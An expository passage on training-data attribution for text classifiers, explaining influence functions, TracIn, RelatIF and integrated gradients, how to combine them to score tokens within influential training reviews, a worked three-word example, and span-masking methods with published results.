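# Locating influential tokens in training data with integrated gradients and influence functions

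## Feature attribution, influence functions and integrated gradients

Feature attribution and influence estimation are two ways of explaining a machine-learning model's output. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as the words of a text, by how much the output depends on each of them. Influence estimation scores the examples the model was trained on by how much each affected the output. A third technique combines the two, scoring the words in an influential training example by how much the example's influence depends on them. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) named this training-feature attribution in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Much of the methodology comes from two 2017 papers, one on influence functions and one on integrated gradients.

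Pezeshkpour and colleagues show why the combination is useful with a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviewers include a numerical rating in the text. The researchers trained the classifier, built on the language model BERT, on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped the prediction for 9% of the test reviews. Replacing each rating with ten minus its value, so that a 1 became a 9, flipped 34%, and putting a 1 into positive reviews and a 10 into negative ones flipped 38%. The classifier could usually rely on the prose when the rating was missing, but a contrary rating overrode the prose in about a third of cases. The rating is an artifact because it correlates with the label in the training data, although the classifier was supposed to judge sentiment from the prose.

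Feature attribution on a test review such as "great movie, 6/10" can mark the "6", which shows that the model relies on the rating but not where it learned to do so. An influence score can retrieve a training review that ends "Rating 8/10", but the review may be several hundred words long, and the reader has to guess which words mattered. Neither method marks the "8/10" inside the training review. Feature attribution helps even less when the test text lacks the pattern, because it can only highlight words that are present.

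### Two kinds of gradient

The parameters of a model, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions or billions of them. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z, which here is a text with its label. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one for each variable, showing how fast the function's value changes when that variable changes a little. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss.

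A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, the token embedding. The token "8" can't be changed by a hundredth, but its embedding is a list of real numbers and can change by any amount. Gradient-based feature attribution on text therefore takes gradients with respect to the embeddings, while influence estimation takes them with respect to the parameters. The two are easy to confuse because the same software routine computes both, but they have different lengths, and the first measures the effect of small changes to the input embeddings while the second measures the effect of small changes to the parameters.

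### The influence function

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example would change if the model had never trained on a particular training example z. Measuring this directly requires removing z and retraining, which is impractical for every example in a large dataset. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead uses a method from robust statistics, which applies calculus to work out how the parameters would change if z were given slightly more weight.

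Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n examples. Add a small extra weight ε to the example z, so that the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and write θ(ε) for the new minimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term yields H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to the parameters. The second yields ∇L(z). Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

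dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and by the chain rule the test loss changes at the rate −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Dropping the minus sign turns a fall in the loss into a positive number:

score(z, test) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that more weight on z would lower the loss on the test example. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that removal would raise the test loss by about score/n.

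Sign conventions vary between papers, and confusing them can reverse the interpretation of a score. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so their helpful examples have negative values. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, use the sign given above. So do Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, but they compute the test loss for the label the model predicted, even when that label is wrong. On a misclassified review, their positive examples are therefore the ones that supported the mistake.

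The gradient ∇L(z) is large when the model fits z badly and close to zero when it fits z well, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have large scores. The gradient ∇L(test) identifies the parameter changes that would matter for this particular prediction. The factor between them, H⁻¹, accounts for all the other training examples. It lets z move the parameters far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, since this barely raises the loss on the other examples, but very little in directions where the loss curves steeply.

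Koh and Liang showed that leaving out H⁻¹ gives misleading influence estimates for a linear classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the test image's label counted as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. But many of the images that were actually harmful had the same label as the test image.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse, but neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice for these reasons. It describes the usual fix, which is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive damping term. G combines the derivatives of the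 model's outputs with respect to its parameters and the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For common losses such as cross-entropy, G has no negative curvature, so adding λI guarantees an inverse. The replacement also slightly changes what the formula estimates. The new parameters must lower the loss on the extra-weighted example while keeping the parameters and predictions close to those of the trained model. The formula for the score has the same form as before, but it no longer requires the trained model to be at a minimum.

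The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has p² entries for a model with p parameters. The standard solution is to avoid computing the full matrix. Koh and Liang use Hessian-vector products to approximate H⁻¹∇L(test) once for each test example, then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a better approximation of the curvature to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the scores performed poorly in most of the settings they tried.

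### Cheaper relatives

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out the Hessian and use the gradient dot product, ∇L(test) · ∇L(z), which is large when a training step on z would also lower the test loss. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that the dot product ranked training examples much as influence functions did on two text tasks, although the experiment with the digits suggests that omitting the Hessian is risky. They estimated that storing BERT's full inverse Hessian would take about 12 petabytes. Their influence functions covered only the top layers of the network, so the agreement may not extend to the whole model.

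TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the course of training instead of analysing its end point. It adds up gradient dot products over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(test, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the size of the training steps at that stage. The sum approximates the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used z. If every step used a single example, the exact totals for all training examples would add up to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training. Practitioners often keep only the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn then reduces to the gradient dot product.

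RelatIF reduces the effect of the outliers by dividing the influence score by a measure of how much the training example z changes the model as a whole. This measure is either the length of the vector H⁻¹∇L(z) or the square root of z's influence on itself. Barshan and colleagues retrieved the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images in a standard object-recognition dataset. The 50,000 results included only 4,869 different training images with plain influence, and about 26,430 with RelatIF. The outliers are useful for finding mislabelled data, but they make it harder to explain why the model called a particular review positive, because the same few examples appear as the explanation for many predictions.

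### Integrated gradients

These scores all apply to whole training examples. Dividing a score among the tokens of a text requires feature attribution, and the obvious first method to try is the gradient, or the gradient times the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of how this fails. Suppose f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods attribute nothing to x, even though the output depends only on x. Similarly, when a classifier is already certain of its answer, changing any word a little hardly affects its output.

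Integrated gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline, x′, is a reference input meant to carry no information. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings made up entirely of zeros, a choice that can change the result. For a function F, an input x and its coordinate i, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

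As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of f in coordinate i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that coordinate moves. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the total change in f.

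A computer replaces the integral by a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

The small example gives 0.8 with five points and 0.96 with twenty-five. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. With one point (m = 1) and a baseline of zero, the sum reduces to gradient times input.

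The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so one can check whether m is large enough by comparing the sum of the approximate scores with that difference. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives the baseline 0.5. The exact scores of all the tokens then total 0.4, and if the rating scores 0.3, it accounts for three quarters of the difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Ideal TracIn scores have a similar property, because both properties follow from the idea that the change in a function between two points is the sum of its small changes along a path between them. In TracIn the path is the one the parameters took during training, and in integrated gradients it runs through the space of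 inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes both as methods that trace a path.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms because they could find no experiment that would separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Besides completeness they set out the following:

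- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the example above.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently their builders wired them.
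- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The rule is useful for any quantity that is itself a sum, TracIn included.
- Symmetry preservation: two features that play interchangeable parts in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

Sensitivity, as the first two axioms define it, is a desirable property, and completeness guarantees part (a) of it. Critics who call integrated gradients sensitive use the word differently, to mean that its scores can change with the choice of baseline or with changes to the input that should not matter.

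A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only methods that integrate gradients along some path always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). Among single paths, only the straight line also preserves symmetry. Averaging over several paths satisfies the axioms too, and can give different answers. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number along the whole path, while averaging over the two orders of switching the features on gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that every proof of uniqueness fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms rule out some bad methods, but they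 do not show that the straight line from zero is the right comparison for a film review.

### From a vector to a token score

On text, the formula gives a separate score to each coordinate of a token's embedding. In the base version of BERT, an embedding has 768 coordinates, none of which means anything to a reader. To get a single score for each token, researchers usually take the sum, mean or norm (the length) of its vector of scores.

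The sum keeps the sign and completeness, so token scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′). The mean is the sum divided by the number of coordinates, so it ranks the tokens of a text in the same order, but its total is smaller by that factor. The norm is never negative, so it measures how strongly a token's coordinates matter but not whether they pushed the explained number up or down. The norms also generally don't add up to F(x) − F(x′).

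Tokens can rank differently depending on whether their coordinate scores are combined by a sum or a norm. For example, with three-coordinate embeddings, one token might have scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, and another 0.1 in each coordinate. The sums are 0.2 and 0.3, which ranks the second token higher, but the norms are about 0.65 and 0.17, which ranks the first higher. The first token's large scores mostly cancel in the sum but not in the norm, which ignores their signs.

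Gradient times input raises the same issue. Han and colleagues take the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding, which is a sum over coordinates, and keep its sign to distinguish support for a prediction from evidence against it. Earlier work on saliency maps often used only the gradient's magnitude. Signed scores can also be added across a phrase. A tokeniser may well split "8/10" into three tokens, and their scores add up to a score for the whole rating. Adding their norms instead can overstate the rating's influence if the tokens have opposing effects on the prediction.

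## Computing which tokens of a training example carry its influence

An influence score is a single number that depends partly on the text of the training example. Feature attribution can divide any number that depends on an input among the parts of that input, so it works on influence scores as well as class probabilities. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes the general method, which is to choose a way of scoring training examples and then apply a feature attribution method to the score. The test example, the training label and the trained parameters stay fixed, and only the training text varies.

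### From reweighting an example to editing it

Koh and Liang had already derived the derivative that this requires. Their original formula gives a little extra weight to a training example z. To estimate the effect of editing z, they instead move weight from z to an edited copy. Write z = (x, y), where x is the token embeddings of the text laid end to end and y is the label, and write z̃ = (x + δ, y) for the edited copy. The quantity to minimise becomes

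R(θ) + εL(z̃, θ) − εL(z, θ)

Setting the gradient to zero, differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero, as before, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ [∇L(z̃) − ∇L(z)]

Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so ε = 1/n replaces z by z̃ completely. By the chain rule,

change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) × [score(z̃, test) − score(z, test)]

An edit that raises the influence score therefore lowers the predicted test loss. The edit can be any size, because ε shifts the weight gradually even when the text changes abruptly. Koh and Liang note that this makes the formula suitable for language, though they did not test it on text. *Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses the formula to score a training word by replacing the word with an unknown-word token or a vector of zeros and taking the difference in influence. It measures influence on the importance of a chosen word in the test example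 rather than on the test loss, but the subtraction is the same. Span masking applies this subtraction to longer runs of text.

When δ is small, a derivative can replace the subtraction:

∇L(z̃) − ∇L(z) ≈ [∇ₓ∇L(z)] δ

The plain ∇ is still the gradient with respect to the parameters, and ∇ₓ differentiates with respect to the embeddings. The matrix ∇ₓ∇L(z) has a row for each parameter and a column for each embedding coordinate. Each entry measures how much the slope of the loss in one parameter changes when one coordinate of the input changes. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

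∇ₓ score(z, test) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z)

which is a list of slopes, one for each embedding coordinate in the training text. Koh and Liang's version has the opposite sign, and their defining equation leaves out the factor 1/n, which they restore when they describe the computation.

They used the derivative to attack an image classifier that told dogs from fish. Starting from a training image, they repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that would most raise the loss on a chosen test image, retraining only the classifier's top layer after each step. For 335 of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right, changing one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for a person to notice, was enough to flip the prediction. Changing ten training images flipped all but one. Because they actually retrained the classifier, this is good evidence that the derivative finds input changes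 that matter. It is weaker evidence about words, because deleting a word is a much larger change than slightly adjusting a pixel.

Koh and Liang also used the derivative to explain a model's errors. They trained a logistic regression on 127 features of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a hospital would readmit them. Before training, they removed most of the children who were not readmitted, which left four children in the training data, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not apparent from the learned weights, since 14 features had larger weights than the "child" feature. For one misclassified child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, and the input derivative showed that the "child" feature contributed significantly to their influence.

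### The order of the calculation

The formula contains two matrices that are too large to store, H⁻¹ and ∇ₓ∇L(z). Doing the work in the right order avoids both:

1. Compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(test) once, as for an ordinary influence score.
2. Compute the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the parameters, and take its dot product with s. The result, s · ∇L(z), is the influence score.
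3. Differentiate that one number with respect to the token embeddings, treating s as a constant.

For step 1, Koh and Liang replace the inversion with a minimisation problem. The vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − ∇L(test)ᵀt satisfies Ht = ∇L(test), so it is the s they want. An iterative method can find it using only products of H with a vector, but each iteration goes through the whole training set. They found a sampling method much faster. It starts with u = ∇L(test) and repeatedly replaces u with ∇L(test) + u − Hᵢu, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. This converges if the loss is scaled so that H is not too large. On a classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, averaging ten runs of 5,000 iterations gave influence scores that closely matched the results of actual retraining.

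Step 3 matters just as much for memory. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and a review of 200 tokens has 153,600 embedding coordinates, so the full matrix of mixed derivatives would have about 17 trillion entries. Taking the dot product with s first leaves a single number to differentiate, so the result has only 153,600 entries.

The number in step 2 can also be read as the rate at which the loss on the training example changes as the parameters move in the direction s. The token gradient measures how much each embedding coordinate affects that rate. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, the token gradient is also the rate at which the gradient of the training loss with respect to the embeddings changes as the parameters move along s.

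The choice of order affects memory. The simplest implementation calls the usual backward routine twice (a double backward pass). Backpropagation, or reverse mode, stores the intermediate values of the forward pass and works backwards through them, so doing it twice means storing the intermediate values of the inner backward pass too. Forward mode computes the derivative in one chosen direction alongside the calculation. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) notes that using forward mode on top of reverse mode avoids the extra storage and is often the most memory-efficient choice in practice. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, finds that the running times are similar up to constant factors and the memory saving is slight, and suggests benchmarking the options on the function at hand. Both works discuss Hessian-vector products, but the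 mixed derivative has the same structure.

### Integrating the influence score

Multiplying the token gradient by the embeddings gives a quick set of token scores, with the usual weakness of gradient times input. To use integrated gradients instead, write q(x) = s · ∇L((x, y), θ) for the influence score as a function of the training text alone, and put q in place of F in the integrated gradients formula. Adding up the coordinates of each token gives its score. By completeness,

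sum of token scores = score(z, test) − score(blank, test)

where the blank example (x′, y) has the baseline embeddings and the same label as z. For a positive film review and a baseline of zeros, it is a review with no words that still counts as positive. The token scores explain why the real review is more or less influential than this blank one, and they add up to the review's own influence only if the blank has none.

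Completeness applies to q with s, the parameters and the Hessian H held fixed. Training a model on the edited review would give slightly different parameters. It would also change H, because the review is one of the n examples that H averages over. With many training examples, these effects are usually small for one edit. But the token scores are shares of an estimated influence, so they need not add up to the difference in loss between two trained models.

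*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) uses a path along which the model changes. It keeps the training inputs fixed and gradually moves the labels of the whole dataset from uninformative baseline values to the real ones. At several points on the path, it finds the best parameters again and recomputes the Hessian. The training examples' contributions add up to the difference in test loss between the model trained on the real labels and the one trained on the baseline labels. The method doesn't divide an example's contribution among its tokens, and a token-level version that changed the model in the same way would need new parameters at every point on the path.

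Yang and colleagues also prove that holding the test gradient and the Hessian constant along their path gives the ordinary influence function. The implied baseline is then a label that makes the example's loss gradient zero. For squared error, that label is the model's own prediction. A whole-example influence score therefore compares the example with one the model already fits perfectly, while integrated gradients over its tokens compares it with a text with no words, which may fit its label badly.

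For completeness to hold, Sundararajan and colleagues require the function to be continuous. The output of a network built from ReLU units, which return max(0, t), is continuous, but its gradient with respect to the parameters may not be. For example, at w = 1, the derivative of max(0, wx − 0.5) with respect to w is 0 when x is below 0.5 and equals x when x is above it, so it jumps from 0 to 0.5 at that point. The influence score depends on these gradients, so it can jump too, and integrating its slopes leaves the jump out. The token scores then won't add up to the total change in influence, however many integration points one uses. BERT's activation function is smooth, which avoids this particular problem.

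Another difficulty is that the table of token embeddings is part of θ. As the vector for "8/10" shrinks to zero, ordinary code still assigns its gradient to the table row for "8/10", so the gradient of the supposedly blank review still depends on which words it contained. The simplest fix is to leave the embedding table out of the influence calculation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues effectively do this by computing influence over BERT's last layer only. The derivative of the influence score with respect to the embeddings still has to pass through the whole network, even though the score covers only one layer.

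### Cost

With m points on the path, integrated gradients needs m double backward passes for each training example, plus a single calculation of s for the test example. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes that a Hessian-vector product takes at most a constant factor (typically 5) times as long as an ordinary gradient, and at most twice the memory. On that estimate, explaining 20 retrieved reviews with 100 points each takes 2,000 double passes, which take up to as long as 10,000 ordinary gradients.

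It therefore makes sense to rank the whole training set by influence first and integrate only for the examples at the top and bottom of the list. The path points can also share a batch. The loss at each point depends only on that point's copy of the embeddings, so one can add the losses, take the dot product of their combined gradient with s, and recover a separate embedding gradient for every point. This reduces the number of calls but not the amount of arithmetic.

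Gradient times input takes one double pass per example. Deleting words one at a time takes one ordinary parameter gradient for each word, plus one for the full text, and needs no derivative with respect to the embeddings. For a short text, deletion can take less compute than integrated gradients.

### A worked example

A classifier with a three-word vocabulary is small enough to check by hand. In place of embeddings, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts of "great", "8/10" and "the" in a review, with weights 1, 2 and 0. The model predicts that a review is positive with probability σ(x₁ + 2x₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The training review contains each word once, the test review contains only "8/10", and both are labeled positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H be the identity matrix.

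For a positive review, the gradient of the loss is −σ(−θ · x)x, where σ(−θ · x) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Below, I call this probability the error.

The influence score is then the product of three things, namely the error on the test review, the error on the training review, and the overlap between the two reviews:

q(x) = σ(−2) × σ(−(x₁ + 2x₂)) × x₂

The overlap is just x₂, because the test review contains nothing but the rating. For the real training review the score is 0.1192 × 0.0474 × 1 = 0.0057, so the review is helpful. Four ways of dividing that influence among the words give the following scores, with totals computed before rounding:

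| Method | great | 8/10 | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.0054 | −0.0051 | 0 | −0.0105 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −0.0067 | +0.0123 | 0 | +0.0057 |
| Removing one word | −0.0086 | +0.0057 | 0 | −0.0029 |
| Integrated gradients from 0.5 for every word | −0.0038 | −0.0015 | 0 | −0.0052 |

The rating is the only word the two reviews share, yet two of the four methods give it a negative score. The product rule explains why. The slope of q with respect to x₂ is

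0.1192 × [e − 2e(1 − e)x₂]

where e is the error on the training review. The term e is positive because more of the rating means more overlap with the test review. The other term is negative because the rating also makes the training review easier to classify, and an easy example has a small loss gradient and little influence. At the real review, e is 0.0474 and the negative term is 0.0904, so the slope is below zero.

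"Great" does not appear in the test review, so it has only the negative effect. Without it, the training review would have an influence of 0.0142 instead of 0.0057, because the prediction would depend on the rating alone and the model would fit the review less well. "The" has neither effect, because it has no weight in the model and does not appear in the test review. A negative score for a word in a helpful review can therefore mean that the review would have been more helpful with less of that word. It does not mean that the word is irrelevant or that it pushed the prediction the wrong way.

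Integrated gradients from zero starts with an empty review, to which the model assigns a probability of one half. The error there is large, so adding some of the rating raises the influence quickly. As more of the review is added, the error shrinks and the slope for the rating falls, turning negative about 59% of the way along the path. Over the whole path, the matching effect contributes +0.0256 and the easier fit contributes −0.0133, for a total of +0.0123.

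The baseline of 0.5 is halfway along the same straight line. Starting there skips most of the stretch where the rating's slope is positive, so the rating's score is negative. Completeness holds for both baselines. A review with half of every word has an influence of 0.0109, more than the real review, and the scores from that baseline add up to the difference of −0.0052. Checking the sum can therefore confirm that the integral is accurate, but it can't show which baseline to use.

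Removing one word and recomputing q gives the exact change for that deletion. These changes don't add up to 0.0057, because the effect of deleting "great" depends on whether the rating is still there. For deleting the rating, gradient times input predicts the wrong sign, while integrated gradients from zero gives the right sign but more than twice the actual size. Calculating the deletion directly is therefore better for finding how a single deletion would change the estimated influence.

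The example also shows why the completeness check is worth running. With 50 points at the ends of equal intervals, as in the earlier sum, the scores computed from the zero baseline total 0.0050 instead of 0.0057, an error of about 12%. With only ten points, at the midpoints of equal intervals, they total 0.0056.

A blank review has no influence in this example only because the classifier lacks an intercept, the constant that most classifiers add to the weighted sum. If we add an intercept with a value of zero and keep H as the identity, a blank review labelled positive pushes the intercept up, which helps on every positive test review. Its influence is 0.0596, compared with 0.0113 for the real review. Integrated gradients from zero gives "great" −0.0246 and the rating −0.0237, so every word that matters has a negative score even though the review is helpful overall. Anyone using the method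 should compute the influence of the blank example and show it next to the token scores.

### Does the sign problem go beyond this example?

The same two effects arise in a neural classifier when influence is computed only for a linear last layer. The loss gradient for that layer is the outer product of the model's class errors and the hidden vector the layer receives. If H is the identity, the influence score is the dot product of the two examples' errors times the dot product of their hidden vectors. Changing a training token alters both factors, so a token can make the hidden vectors more alike while also reducing the model's errors on the training example. Both effects remain with a realistic Hessian, but the formula is more complicated.

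Bacha and George give an example in which the problem does not appear. They fit a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. All but one of the training points lie on the first axis, so the remaining point, (0, c), is the only evidence about the second feature. For a test point (0, t), their method correctly assigns the whole prediction to the second feature of that training point. But the method divides up the prediction, written as a sum of training labels times coefficients. With the fitted matrix held fixed, each coefficient is proportional to the training input, so no error term enters.

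An influence score for the same regression does contain the error on the training point. Differentiating it shows that gradient times input incorrectly gives the informative feature a negative score whenever c² is greater than λ, which is when the regression has recovered more than half of the true slope. Integrated gradients from zero still gives the feature a positive score, because only that feature differs from the baseline and so it receives the full influence.

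### Explaining influence or explaining the class

Running ordinary integrated gradients on the model's class output for an influential training example explains that output, not the example's influence. In the worked example, the class output before conversion to a probability is 3, and integrated gradients from zero divides it into 1 for "great", 2 for "8/10" and 0 for "the". These scores do not depend on the test review.

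The influence scores depend on the test review. If it contains only "great" instead of only "8/10", the influence of the training review becomes 0.0128, and integrated gradients from zero gives "great" +0.0428 and the rating −0.0300. The two tokens swap roles, while the class-output scores stay the same. Bacha and George found the same dependence in photographs. In a training image containing both a person and a dog, the most influential region was whichever of the two the test image showed.

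The class-output version shows which words the trained model uses to classify the training example, but not which of those words link the example to the test prediction. It takes less compute because it needs only ordinary gradients. Published descriptions don't always make clear which version was used. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define training-feature attribution through the gradient of the influence, but their appendix describes taking token gradients of either the class output or the influence score, then averaging over the embedding coordinates. Anyone reproducing a combination such as "influence plus integrated gradients" needs to establish whether the integrated gradients were computed for the class output or the influence score.

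Token scores also depend on the choice of influence score. Bacha and George mainly use the cosine similarity between the training and test gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. They were less satisfied with influence functions, whose top-ranked images were often atypical or had a high loss. Pezeshkpour and colleagues use RelatIF, a rescaled influence score from Barshan and colleagues. The divisor in RelatIF also depends on the training text, so differentiating RelatIF adds each token's effect on the divisor to that token's score.

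In the worked example without an intercept, dividing by the length of the training gradient cancels the training error and leaves 0.1192 × x₂/√(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²). Gradient times input now gives "great" −0.0229, the rating +0.0459 and "the" −0.0229. The rating has the expected sign, but "the" has a negative score only because it makes the training gradient longer. Integrated gradients from zero gives no result, since the ratio is undefined for an empty review and its slopes grow without limit near zero. Holding the divisor fixed at its value for the real review avoids both problems and gives the token scores in the table, multiplied by a constant.

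## Masking spans, and linking test spans to training spans

The simplest alternative to differentiating an influence score is to mask part of the training text and compute the score again. This is Koh and Liang's subtraction for an edited training example, with the mask as the edit, and it works for a phrase as well as a single word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method for text classifiers in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, because a long document is a poor explanation when the model's decision depends on only part of it. They also extended it to link a span of the training text to a span of the test text.

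### Masking one text or both

Write z∖a for a copy of the training example z that has mask tokens in place of span a and keeps the original label. The score for the span, which Zhang and colleagues call IF+, is

IF+(a) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z) − ∇L(z∖a)] = score(z, test) − score(z∖a, test)

A positive value means that the example is more helpful with the span than without it.

IF++ masks a span b of the test text as well. It starts from the importance of each span, which is the rise in an example's loss when one masks the span. IF++ estimates how much more important b would become if training made a slightly more important:

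IF++(a, b) = [∇L(test) − ∇L(test∖b)]ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(z) − ∇L(z∖a)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives a combination of four ordinary influence scores, one for each pairing of a masked or unmasked training text with a masked or unmasked test text. Zhang and colleagues swap the terms in the first bracket, which reverses the sign of the result. In their version, a span paired with itself cannot score above zero, so the most negative scores indicate the strongest links.

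TracIn+ and TracIn++ use the same subtractions without the Hessian. Early checkpoints can be far from the final model, so both methods replace TracIn's checkpoints with three copies of the final model, each moved by one small training step on a random batch. They then add up the gradient products over the copies. Zhang and colleagues call the version without masking TracInF. TracIn++ needs only four gradients per copy for each pair of spans.

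### Results on reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa-large. They trained only its last two layers and the output layer. The datasets were MAMS (restaurant reviews, with 11,186 training examples) and Sentihood (comments about places, with 2,977). Each example pairs a text with one aspect, such as the food or the service, and the label is the sentiment towards that aspect. A review that praises the service and complains about the food therefore appears twice with different labels, and only part of its text supports each label.

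To find those parts, the researchers asked a question-answering model questions such as "How is the service?" and used its answers as the spans. In a sample of 100, about 70% of the model's answers matched the correct span exactly. The researchers discarded test cases with wrong spans but left the errors in the training set. Every training example came with one span already chosen, so the experiment tests how well the methods rank training examples, not whether masking can find the right span within a text.

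The table gives the results for the ten highest-ranked training examples, averaged over 200 test cases per dataset. Label agreement is the percentage of those examples that have the test example's label. Semantic agreement is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the training and test spans, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Text masked | Label agreement, MAMS | Label agreement, Sentihood | Semantic agreement, MAMS | Semantic agreement, Sentihood |
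|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | none | 21.6 | 53.0 | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| IF+ | training | 25.7 | 41.9 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| IF++ | both | 65.4 | 62.0 | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| TracInF | none | 38.2 | 55.9 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| TracIn+ | training | 8.6 | 18.2 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| TracIn++ | both | 78.0 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the span-based methods outperform the others. The table supports this for the two methods that mask both texts, but masking only the training span lowered label agreement in three of the four comparisons. Agreement was lowest for TracIn+ on MAMS, at 8.6%. MAMS has three labels, so a random ranking would agree at least a third of the time if the labels have the same proportions in the training and test sets. TracIn+ is so far below that level that it must be systematically ranking examples with a different label from the test example too high.

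The researchers suggest that label agreement is too simple a measure. TracIn+ does have the second-highest semantic agreement on MAMS, but it has the lowest on Sentihood.

Plain IF is also below a third on MAMS, possibly because of a difference in sign. The paper prints IF with Koh and Liang's minus sign and IF+ without it, and doesn't specify whether the highest or lowest scores rank first. Sorting both from highest to lowest would put harmful examples first for IF and helpful spans first for IF+.

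### Why masking only the training span can backfire

The small classifier from the worked example shows how TracIn+ could end up favouring the wrong label. Give it an intercept with a value of zero and a fourth word, "2/10", with a weight of −2. The test review again contains only "8/10" and is positive. One training review, labelled positive, contains "great", "8/10" and "the". Another, labelled negative, contains only "2/10". With H as the identity matrix and masking treated as deletion, the ratings score as follows:

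| Masked training span | IF+ | IF++ (masking "8/10" in the test review) |
|---|---|---|
| "8/10" in the positive review | −0.021 | +0.090 |
| "2/10" in the negative review | +0.045 | −0.145 |

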